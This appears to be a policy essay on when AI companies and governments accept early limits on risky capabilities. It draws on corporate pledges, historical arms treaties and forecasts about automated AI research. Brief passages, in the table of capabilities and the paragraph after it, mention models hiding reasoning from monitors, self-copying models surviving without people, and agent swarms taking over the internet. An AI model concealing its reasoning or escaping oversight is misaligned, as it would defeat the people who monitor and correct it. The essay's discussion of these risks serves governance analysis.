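Fear of falling behind may have been the stronger motive. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* relays Wall Street Journal reporting that some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" in 2019 and never wanted it. Microsoft accepted the clause because the company was so far behind in AI. In the cost model, the benefit of signing (*B*) was an entire technology partnership, far more than goodwill. Microsoft might have signed even if it had thought AGI fairly likely.

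By 2025 Altman reportedly thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's Nadella was skeptical, and dismissed the idea of a company announcing its own AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft still wanted the clause gone, because OpenAI's declaration threatened its rights and could come whether or not the technology deserved the name. A simple version of the case for asking early would have predicted that Microsoft, doubting AGI was near, would be happy to leave the clause alone. Landymore adds that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. A company that signs an early limit has to estimate the chance that someone will invoke it, which can be much higher than the chance of the event itself.

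Microsoft had leverage because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure, and $20 billion of funding depended on the restructuring. So the two companies rewrote the contract. A large penalty for breaking the original contract would have made no difference, since neither company broke it. The public was supposed to benefit from AGI under the nonprofit's control, but it took no part in the negotiations and lost out. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss".

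### Promising to help a rival

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, committed the company to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The charter described the timeline to AGI as uncertain and did not estimate how likely such a situation was.

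About 14 months later, when no rival was close to AGI, OpenAI's deal with Microsoft threatened the promise. According to a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 and summarized by Tech Brew, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, had put preserving the promise at the top of a list of safety demands during the talks. As the deal was closing, he found that it gave Microsoft the power to block OpenAI from merging with a rival. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the investigation's account of the argument that followed. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him.

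OpenAI's promise became harder to keep as soon as the company took money from Microsoft, which would lose if the promise were kept. Microsoft had little reason to pay for research that OpenAI might hand to a competitor, however small the chance. People who worry about early promises usually expect the trouble to start later, when the capability gets close.

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive and might have defended the charter. But after it fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI's staff got him reinstated. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Law Review survey, cites this as a sign that the company may already have drifted far from its original commitments.

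State officials did more. A US charity has a legal duty to pursue its stated purpose, and the state attorney general can enforce that duty. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit a minority shareholder with no control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware rejected that plan and got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit's mission above profit in decisions about safety and security. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's charter, including the promise to stop and assist, remains binding. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice of changes that could weaken the attorneys general's oversight, and they can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreements.

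That gives the charter an outsider with standing to object when the parties want to change the terms, which the Microsoft clause lacked. It is doubtful that the promise would ever lead OpenAI to stop. Insiders told the New Yorker that the charter no longer guides the company. Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) sets out five new principles that don't repeat the promise, although he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before going further. OpenAI also decides which projects count as value-aligned and which are close to AGI. When several companies are within months of one another, it can reasonably answer that none of them is about to build AGI before it does.

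### Google and weapons

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons was a response to work it was already doing. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its involvement in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles under which Google would not pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but would continue other work for the military.

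Soon after making the pledge, in October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required government certifications, so the pledge may not have been the only reason.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, after 80 months. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis explained the new principles by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all made their models available for American defense work. Google had made the pledge under pressure from staff it was afraid to lose. That pressure had since weakened, and the business had grown.

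Google's 2018 promise on military AI is a poor test of whether companies accept limits on remote capabilities, because military AI was already a real issue for the company. It does show that promises about visible problems can fail too. Still, it lasted more than twice as long as Anthropic's promise to pause, and Google kept it at least once when doing so was expensive.

### A pledge with no takers

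The Windfall Clause (2020) relied more openly on low probabilities than any of these promises. It was a legal version of Bostrom's sharing pledge. A company that signed would agree to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them, such as profits above 1% of the world's economic output (now a little over $1 trillion a year). O'Keefe and his coauthors thought such profits unlikely but not implausible, and argued that signing could gain a company goodwill from the public, its staff and governments.

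No leading AI company has announced that it adopted the clause. The most similar measure a company has put in place was OpenAI's profit cap, which predated the clause by a year.

The lack of signatures counts against the view that doubt is enough to make companies sign. Part of the explanation may be that the promise cost more than it appeared to. Suppose a company saw a 0.1% chance of earning $2 trillion in some future year and would have to donate a fifth of everything above $1 trillion. Its expected cost would be $200 million, before any discount for the wait. That is small beside the possible profits but still more than most boards would give away for a little praise. There may have been very little praise to gain, because hardly anyone outside a small research community was asking companies to sign. Even when *p* is low, a company needs some *B* to make a promise, and nobody with power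 over the companies was offering any.

### Bombs from balloons

In July 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, governments agreed to ban dropping "projectiles and explosives from balloons" or by similar new methods. Some delegates wanted a permanent ban, but an American officer, William Crozier, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that the balloons of the day couldn't be steered and would scatter their explosives uselessly over soldiers and civilians. But he thought a future aircraft might hit a decisive target and shorten a war, and he didn't want to give up that possibility before anyone knew whether it was real.

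The delegates said explicitly that they could agree because the weapon was useless for now and they would be free again if it became useful. Count Zeppelin flew his first airship a year later, and the Wright brothers flew an airplane in December 1903.

The ban expired in 1905. At a second conference, in 1907, governments renewed it until the end of a third conference, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia, which had all signed in 1899, refused to sign again. Britain, which had refused in 1899, signed this time, probably because aircraft threatened to make its navy a less reliable defense. The ban applied only in wars where every country fighting had accepted it, so the refusals made it nearly worthless. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped grenades on Ottoman positions in Libya. German airships were bombing Belgian cities by August 1914, and the war prevented the third conference.

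In 1907 the governments also extended an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attack "by whatever means", so that it included aircraft. They found it easier to agree on how to use the new weapon than on whether to have it. The extended rule stayed formally in force, but in later wars governments often ignored it too.

A companion declaration from 1899 had a different weakness. It banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, a weapon no army then had. At Ypres in April 1915, the German army released chlorine from thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Germany could argue that a cylinder was not a projectile. The drafters had banned the delivery method they could imagine, much as the early British commission on cars worried about dust.

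### An empty continent

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has done far better. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to use the continent only for peaceful purposes. They banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there, and set aside the territorial claims seven of them had made. Any of the twelve could inspect any other's stations at any time.

There was a small but real chance of military rivalry in Antarctica. In 1952 Argentine forces had fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. But no country had found much military use for the continent, and each had more to fear from a rival's base there than to gain from its own.

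The Antarctic Treaty left out mining, which nobody could then do profitably. When oil prices rose in the 1970s, the parties began to take the possibility seriously, and in 1988 they completed a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules. Australia and France refused to sign it the following year, after an Argentine supply ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic coast and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. In 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead.

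So governments tightened the limit as mining the resource became more likely, which is the opposite of what the acceptance window would predict. But mining never became very likely. It remained far more expensive under those conditions than elsewhere, and most of the parties had no company waiting to start.

### Weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits governments from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, or stationing them on the Moon. This was already feasible when they gave it up. In 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defense secretary, had said that either superpower could place nuclear weapons in orbit, but that it would not be a rational strategy for the foreseeable future. Missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control, and the treaty didn't restrict them.

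The Soviet Union soon tested the limits of the treaty's wording by developing a missile that went partway into orbit and came down before completing a circuit. The United States announced this in November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, and accepted that it was not a violation. It wasn't willing to risk the treaty over a weapon it considered inferior to an ordinary missile.

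The treaty's wording also leaves a gap over resources, because it forbids countries to claim territory in space but doesn't mention minerals that a company digs up. A 2015 American law gives US citizens the right to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and the Moon, and several other countries have adopted similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have closed the gap by having governments set up an international system for sharing the benefits of lunar resources once mining was about to become feasible. This was close to an if-then commitment, made when mining was decades away. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all stayed out. American companies and space enthusiasts had lobbied against the agreement because they expected to do the mining and didn't want to have to share the benefits.

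### Lasers that blind

In the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, governments agreed not to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies were close to being able to use such weapons. The American military had been developing a rifle-mounted laser, which it canceled that October, and a Chinese manufacturer had been advertising another. The Red Cross had spent years persuading governments that deliberately blinding soldiers was especially cruel.

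The protocol came late for a ban on a speculative capability, because delegates could already look at prototypes and hear doctors describe the injuries. It is often cited as a ban that came before the weapon, and armies have not made blinding lasers a regular part of war, but it supports waiting for visible danger at least as well as it supports asking for limits early. Governments also gave up very little. They kept lasers for finding ranges, guiding bombs, disabling sensors and temporarily dazzling people, and they accepted no liability for blindness that these lasers caused by accident.

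### Why some of the bans lasted

For Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the main question is how useful a weapon seems to the armies that would give it up, compared with how horrible or destabilizing it seems to everyone. They add that clear rules, workable verification and a small number of countries make an agreement easier to keep. The comparison helps explain the cases here, since bombing from the air became enormously useful while blinding soldiers and putting bombs in orbit did not.

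Substitutes help explain why governments accepted some of these bans more readily than others. They could give up orbiting bombs because they had missiles, and blinding lasers because bullets and dazzling lasers served most of the same purposes. In 1907 nothing else could do what aircraft were expected to do. An AI company might likewise accept a ban more readily if something close to the banned capability stayed legal. Amodei's distinction between fully automated AI research and researchers' ordinary use of AI would allow for such a substitute. But when the substitute is this close to the banned activity, it is hard to tell the two apart. The ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem because a weapon's design usually shows what it is for.

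Not all of these treaties needed strong verification. The Antarctic Treaty has strong inspections, but the laser protocol has none, and the Outer Space Treaty gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite. The laser protocol and the Outer Space Treaty held because countries had little to gain by cheating. When countries have more to gain, they need to watch each other more closely. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals, which Forethought takes as models for its proposed deals, relied on satellites for verification, and START added on-site inspections.

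Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that a country reveals its weaknesses to an enemy. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both conditions. AI companies have a commercial version of this problem. An inspector who can tell whether a company is training a forbidden model may also learn the methods that give the company an advantage, so the company may refuse an inspector who also works for its rivals.

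Expiry dates may sometimes be useful, though the balloon ban's five-year term looks like a mistake. Barbara Koremenos argues in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that a short term can persuade countries to join when they don't yet know whether they will gain or lose, because they can renegotiate once they have learned more. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, partly because countries such as Italy and West Germany were reluctant to renounce the bomb forever. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. By then most of them had lived without nuclear weapons for a generation, and the treaty gave them some assurance that their neighbors would also go without them.

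It also matters whether a ban ends or continues when nobody can agree. The balloon ban ended unless governments renewed it, so the countries that wanted aircraft only had to do nothing. The Antarctic mining ban stays in force unless governments change it. From 2048 any party can call for a review, but governments can't lift the ban until they have binding rules to replace it. An AI limit could have a five-year term and still avoid lapsing as the balloon ban did in 1905, if it renewed automatically unless the companies agreed to end it.

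### States and companies

These treaties are an imperfect guide to what companies will do. A limit on companies should be easier to enforce, because a government can fine a company, take its profits or order it to stop, while no court can compel the United States or Russia to keep a treaty. But companies have stronger financial reasons to resist a limit. A government that gives up mining in Antarctica has no investors in the mine to answer to. An AI company may have raised billions of dollars on the expectation that it will build what the limit would forbid, and a rival can take its customers in months.

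Companies are also less durable than governments. Most of the governments that signed in 1959 still exist or have a recognized successor. OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice since its charter, and each time new investors had a say in what its earlier promises would mean.

The bans that held are mostly on things that hardly anyone came to want, so they are weak evidence about automated AI research, which companies already want very much. Only the balloon ban covered something that the countries it was meant to restrain kept strongly wanting, and it failed. But one failure more than a century ago can't establish a rule, especially since the ban's drafters deliberately made it easy to escape.

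The Outer Space Treaty may yet provide a better test. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing an orbital nuclear weapon meant to destroy satellites. Russia denied this, and that April it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called on countries not to develop such weapons. Ground-based missiles are a good substitute for orbiting bombs when the target is a city, but perhaps not when the aim is to disable hundreds of satellites without warning.

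## How long the window lasts and what closes it

The window for getting a limit accepted is much shorter for some capabilities than for others. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has been in force for almost 60 years. Automated AI research went from a guess in Anthropic's first safety framework to a goal with a deadline at OpenAI in about two years.

A window can't open until somebody can describe the capability well enough to limit it. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for how governments can prepare to regulate AI, argues that the precautionary principle starts from uncertainty about the risks, so it "offers little guidance about what, specifically, to regulate". Amodei similarly wrote in June 2026 that the right policies would have been hard to design in the early years of AI policy, even if the will to act had existed, because nobody knew what form AI's effects would take. Anthropic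 had this problem in 2023, when it couldn't yet define level 4 and promised to do so later.

The window narrows as the company comes to think the capability likely, or as the reward for building it grows. If that happens before anyone has described the capability, there may never be a time when the company would both understand the request and expect to give up little by agreeing to it.

The cost model gives a rough idea of how long this takes. A company signs as long as the goodwill it earns (*B*) is more than it expects to give up. Let *E* be that expected cost today, and *g* the factor by which it grows each year. The window then lasts *T* years, where

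T = ln(B ÷ E) ÷ ln(g)

The company in the earlier example gets $200 million of goodwill for an expected cost of $50 million. It stays willing for two years if the expected cost doubles every year, and for about seven months if the cost grows tenfold a year. Advocates can't extend the window much by making the promise more rewarding. Doubling the goodwill would add a year in the first case and less than four months in the second.

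### How long promises have lived

Companies don't publish their expected costs, but their promises are dated, so the table shows the number of months from each promise to its first real test or its end.

| Promise | Made | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: define level 4 before training a level 3 model | September 2023 | Withdrawn, March 2025 | 18 |
| Anthropic: level 3 safeguards against misuse | September 2023 | Tested and kept, May 2025 | 20 |
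| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | Withdrawn, February 2026 | 29 |
| OpenAI: restrict work on a Critical model | December 2023 | Tested in a revised form, August 2026 | 32 |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' returns | March 2019 | Removed, October 2025 | 79 |
| Google: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | Removed, February 2025 | 80 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: AGI clause | July 2019 | Emptied, April 2026 | 81 |

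The promises from 2018 and 2019 lasted more than twice as long as those from 2023, but all five that companies dropped ended between February 2025 and April 2026. If promises ended simply because of their age, the older ones should have ended first. It seems more likely that something changed around 2025 that made promises of every age harder to keep.

Seven promises are a small sample, and most of them became famous because they failed. The table also leaves out promises that nobody has tested or withdrawn. One is OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead, which is still formally in force after 104 months.

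More importantly, these figures measure how long a promise lasted, which may be longer than the company would have been willing to make it. Withdrawing a promise is embarrassing, so a company may keep one it would no longer make. For Anthropic's pause, the dates give only an upper limit of 29 months, by which time the company would not have made the promise again, though it might have refused much sooner.

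The dates of new promises are a better guide to when companies were willing to agree. Among the five companies compared earlier, Anthropic was the first to promise to stop development under some condition, in September 2023, and Meta was the last, in February 2025. So at least one leading company was still willing to make such a promise 17 months after the first. Companies may also have been willing before and after these dates, since hardly anyone had asked for such promises before 2023, and Meta published when it did because of the deadline it had accepted at Seoul.

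### How fast a capability stops being speculative

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment in this reasoning test, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

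AI agents have also quickly become better at AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A company that updated its forecasts every March would have missed both changes so far.

Agents that fail at more than half of such tasks are still some way from replacing researchers. Their success rate ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's earlier report of the same title, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

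OpenAI changed its expectations before its agents scored well, though. In the fall of 2025, it publicly set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its September report, OpenAI said it had met the goal and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company that has set a deadline for a capability no longer thinks it unlikely, so OpenAI's doubt about automated research was gone about a year before its agents reached 46%. Advocates who use test scores to decide when to ask will probably ask too late.

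### When the company starts to believe

When one company comes to believe a capability is likely, others can quickly do the same, because the evidence is often public. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded in his newsletter that all the pieces were in place to automate the engineering side of AI development (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). He thought that if current trends continued, people should also prepare for models creative enough to replace human researchers at coming up with new ideas. He relied mainly on published papers and released products. Anyone at a rival company could have read the same papers, so an advocate can't count on finding one leading company that still doubts a capability after the others have stopped doubting it.

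A month later, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro asked for a way for companies and governments to slow or temporarily pause AI development together (Quartz, 2026). Now that Anthropic thought the capability was likely, it had more to lose by making the promise alone, but it also had a reason to want a joint one.

Once a company believes a capability is likely, it may also make that capability part of its safety plan. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope recursive self-improvement will produce a breakthrough in alignment, with AI systems finding new ways to make AI follow human intentions. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. A company that gave up automated research in 2023 would have given up some unlikely profits, but by late 2026 it would also have been giving up what it hoped would make its AI safe. Warning the company about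 the danger could then make it want the capability more. OpenAI adds that these benefits don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement, and admits that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely.

Hacking ability has become useful for safety in a more ordinary way. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding the 18,000 security issues the company fixed in its systems this autumn. If Anthropic had promised not to build models that are good at finding security flaws, it would not have had that help.

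### Revenue and spending commitments

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If the cost of keeping a limit grows as fast as revenue, the company in the example would stop being willing to sign within seven months, even if it thought the capability no more likely than before.

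The same securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic doesn't have to pay it all at once, and its revenue is still growing, but it has committed to spending money it can earn only if its business becomes much larger. Limiting a capability might therefore now endanger the company's ability to pay its bills, whereas earlier it put a possible windfall at risk.

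Limits on a single model can be much less disruptive, as OpenAI's experience in August shows. After the company restricted work on Astra, the computing power it devoted to reinforcement learning and related experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week. But OpenAI moved most of that computing power to other models. The amount they used rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, which implies that total use fell by only around 2%. Researchers told the company that they had found other uses for the computers.

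A narrow limit is easier for a company to accept because its most expensive equipment doesn't sit idle. For the same reason, the limit slows overall progress less than it seems to. OpenAI concludes that any discussion of pacing has to cover what happens to the computing power that a restriction frees up.

### Investors and stock listings

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Karpf notes that Anthropic had been promoting a possible market of $30 trillion before the offering.

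Once an AI company is listed on the stock market, a promise to limit a capability can become costly years before the capability arrives. People who buy its shares are partly paying for a chance at enormous profits, although Bostrom thought in 2014 that managers and investors would ignore possibilities as remote as a trillion-dollar profit. If the company promised to give up a capability that those investors were counting on, its share price could fall the same day. The company would find it much harder to treat a small probability as zero once the market had put a price on it.

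So far the evidence that shareholders punish restraint is weak. Eleven days after its listing, Anthropic announced its training delay and 14-day wait. Its shares had slipped below the $83 offering price the week before, but in early trading that day they were up about 8%, at $98.85, according to The Straits Times. Investors may have liked the news, or thought a six-week delay was too short to matter. One morning's trading can't show how they would react if the company gave up a whole line of research.

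### Rivals at home and in China

Competition closes the window by making it riskier to act alone. According to Parekh, Amodei wrote in a November essay that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A limit that covers only American companies could therefore last roughly that long at most.

Suppose the law imposed a 90-day wait, the upper end of Amodei's range, on each new generation of models. If all progress stopped during the wait and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a twelve-month lead after four. With a 60-day wait, those leads would last three and six generations. Amodei wants democracies to slow down only by as much as their lead, so under these assumptions his waiting period would have to end within a few generations. In practice, companies would make some progress during the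 wait, so the lead would shrink more slowly. The export controls on China that Amodei wants to keep might also preserve the lead for longer.

Competition may sometimes work in favor of limits. Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. In the model, the practice now brings those companies more goodwill. This probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It also depends on companies competing for human researchers, which they may do less as AI takes over the research.

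Häggström holds that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. This position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". If a company accepted it, competition would do little to close the window. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build AI first. They disagree partly about values and partly about whether stopping one company would delay the danger or only change who causes it.

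### Governments that want the capability

Governments are supposed to enforce limits on AI, but they also want to use it. A company that gives up a capability its government wants may lose contracts and political protection, and officials may be slow to enforce a promise they would prefer the company to break. Google dropped its pledge on weapons after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to American defense work.

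Government demand can also defeat a limit that governments have agreed to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that states expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile AI chips so they could keep developing AI in secret. Some may already have chips in military data centers that they won't let foreign inspectors enter. Each state would then have reason to fear that the others were cheating, even if none was. A war between the United States and China would make this much worse, since either might think that more advanced AI would decide the outcome.

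Governments can change their minds quickly in either direction. Parekh recalls that Washington called the industry's September appeal for pacing a hoax. Within three weeks of that appeal, Trump had signed an AI safety accord with six companies.

### Cheaper training and released models

A limit on one company matters less once many others can build the same thing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, someone with 1,000 of the same chips could train an equally capable model about four years from now at the slower rate, or less than 14 months from now at the faster rate.

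Laws that define dangerous models by how much computing power it took to train them are already becoming outdated. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶.

Publishing a model's weights makes the problem more immediate. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but a cluster of a few can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary external drive. Barnett argues that even an unreleased model is hard to get rid of, because training produces many copies and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that all of them are gone. He therefore thinks governments should limit training rather than wait to control how people use the result.

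The spread of a capability also gives companies a respectable reason to refuse to limit it. If anyone can download a model that helps with hacking, a company that withholds its own model keeps little from attackers and denies defenders the same help. OpenAI's competitor clause allows for this situation. The argument is weaker when the company's model is much better than anything people can download, as Astra was at hacking when OpenAI released it.

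### Willing but no longer able

Unlike the acceptance window, which depends on whether companies would agree, Barnett's window depends on whether governments could still restrain AI if they wanted to. His plan would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and restrict research that makes dangerous models cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models. He lists 15 developments that could make the plan difficult or impossible and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. The table groups most of them by his ratings.

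| Can governments reverse it? | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training keeps getting cheaper |
| Almost impossible | Someone builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Almost impossible | Someone releases a model that can copy itself and survive without people |
| Difficult | Too many chips are in places that nobody can track |
| Difficult | Developers learn to train one model across many small sites |
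| Difficult | The public comes to depend on AI |
| Yes | AI companies gain political influence |
| Yes | States refuse inspections |
| Yes | Governments are unwilling to punish violations |

Most of the reversible developments are political, and the ones that governments could almost never reverse are technical, which is a serious problem for people who would wait until the danger is visible. A frightening accident might make companies and governments willing to accept a limit within weeks, as the Hugging Face break-in partly did, but it wouldn't bring back lost chips or make training expensive again. A limit can work only if someone agrees to it while it can still be enforced.

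Barnett thinks governments can keep their options open at a relatively small cost. They could find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power in large data centers instead of owning chips. A handful of factories still make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could keep track of new chips fairly easily if they started soon.

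These measures don't forbid any capability, but companies that doubt the danger may still find them expensive. A chipmaker would have to pay for the tracking hardware whether or not dangerous AI ever arrived, just as a developer would have to pay for the audits in SB 1047.

Barnett also concedes that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But that would have been equally good advice in 2016, and a government can't use it to decide how much to spend this year. His case is stronger for chips than for the dangers of particular models, because officials can already count factories and data centers.

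### What companies still call remote

By late 2026, advocates could still call few dangerous capabilities speculative, given the leading companies' public statements. The table also includes one major benefit for comparison.

| Capability | What the company or its leader said in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A swarm of agents that takes over the internet | Amodei (September): perhaps within 6 to 12 months |
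| An automated AI researcher under human supervision | OpenAI (September): the goal is March 2028 |
| AI that builds its own successors without people | Amodei, quoted by The Straits Times (November): not yet possible, but perhaps "in the near future" |
| Reasoning that a model hides inside ordinary text | OpenAI (September): no evidence of it in Astra |
| Curing most major diseases | Amodei (September): possible in the next 5 to 10 years |

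None of these statements describes a capability as unlikely. The longest forecast is for curing diseases, which nobody is asking companies to give up.

Hidden reasoning may be the best remaining candidate for an early limit. OpenAI calls its ability to monitor a model's written reasoning a core goal of its research, and it hasn't yet seen a model conceal one line of thought inside another. By promising not to release a model that does this, OpenAI would give up little today and would protect its ability to monitor reasoning. But Astra was already better than its predecessor at controlling its reasoning, so this window may close soon.

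Many people outside the leading companies still doubt that AI will soon improve itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accuses the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. In the same article, Noah Giansiracusa says that more code written by AI shows only that the technology is helpful. They may be right, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have to keep any promise to limit this capability, and the critics' doubt doesn't reduce what those companies would expect to give up.

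If Riedl is right that the talk is hype, the companies may privately think self-improvement less likely than they say in public, and so should still be willing to give it up for little in return. Amodei already says no company should let models build their successors without people, so an advocate could ask him to promise that Anthropic never will. If he refused, that would be some evidence that he takes the prospect seriously and doesn't want to rule it out.

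### Reopening a closed window

A window can reopen when competitors have less to gain from racing. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the leading naval powers. Good arguments had not stopped their hugely expensive naval race. The powers agreed only once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for a larger navy.

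Something similar could happen to AI companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. If their revenue stopped growing, they might welcome a joint limit that let them cut costs without falling behind one another, or they might gamble on a breakthrough to rescue them. The naval treaty is also a warning, because the powers responded to it partly by building more heavy cruisers, which it limited in size but not in number. OpenAI similarly redirected the computing power it had been using for Astra.

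More accidents could also reopen the window. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI down eventually, either because of its speed or because misuse and loss of control keep happening. He describes support for pacing as fragile, "waxing and waning by the week". He worries most that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice. Unless someone does so beforehand, he expects policymakers who suddenly want to act to turn to a flawed version. It may therefore be best to draft a limit while the window is closed, so that it is ready when the next accident makes companies willing to sign.

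The AI Futures Project has already drafted a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China could verify, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. He admits that the audience will probably not listen, but thinks it is still worth recommending what would actually be good.

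New evidence about safety might also reopen the window. In his November essay, Amodei rejected a pause partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an if-then commitment without a threshold, and Anthropic could make it much more useful by writing down now, while it is still confident, what evidence would change its mind.
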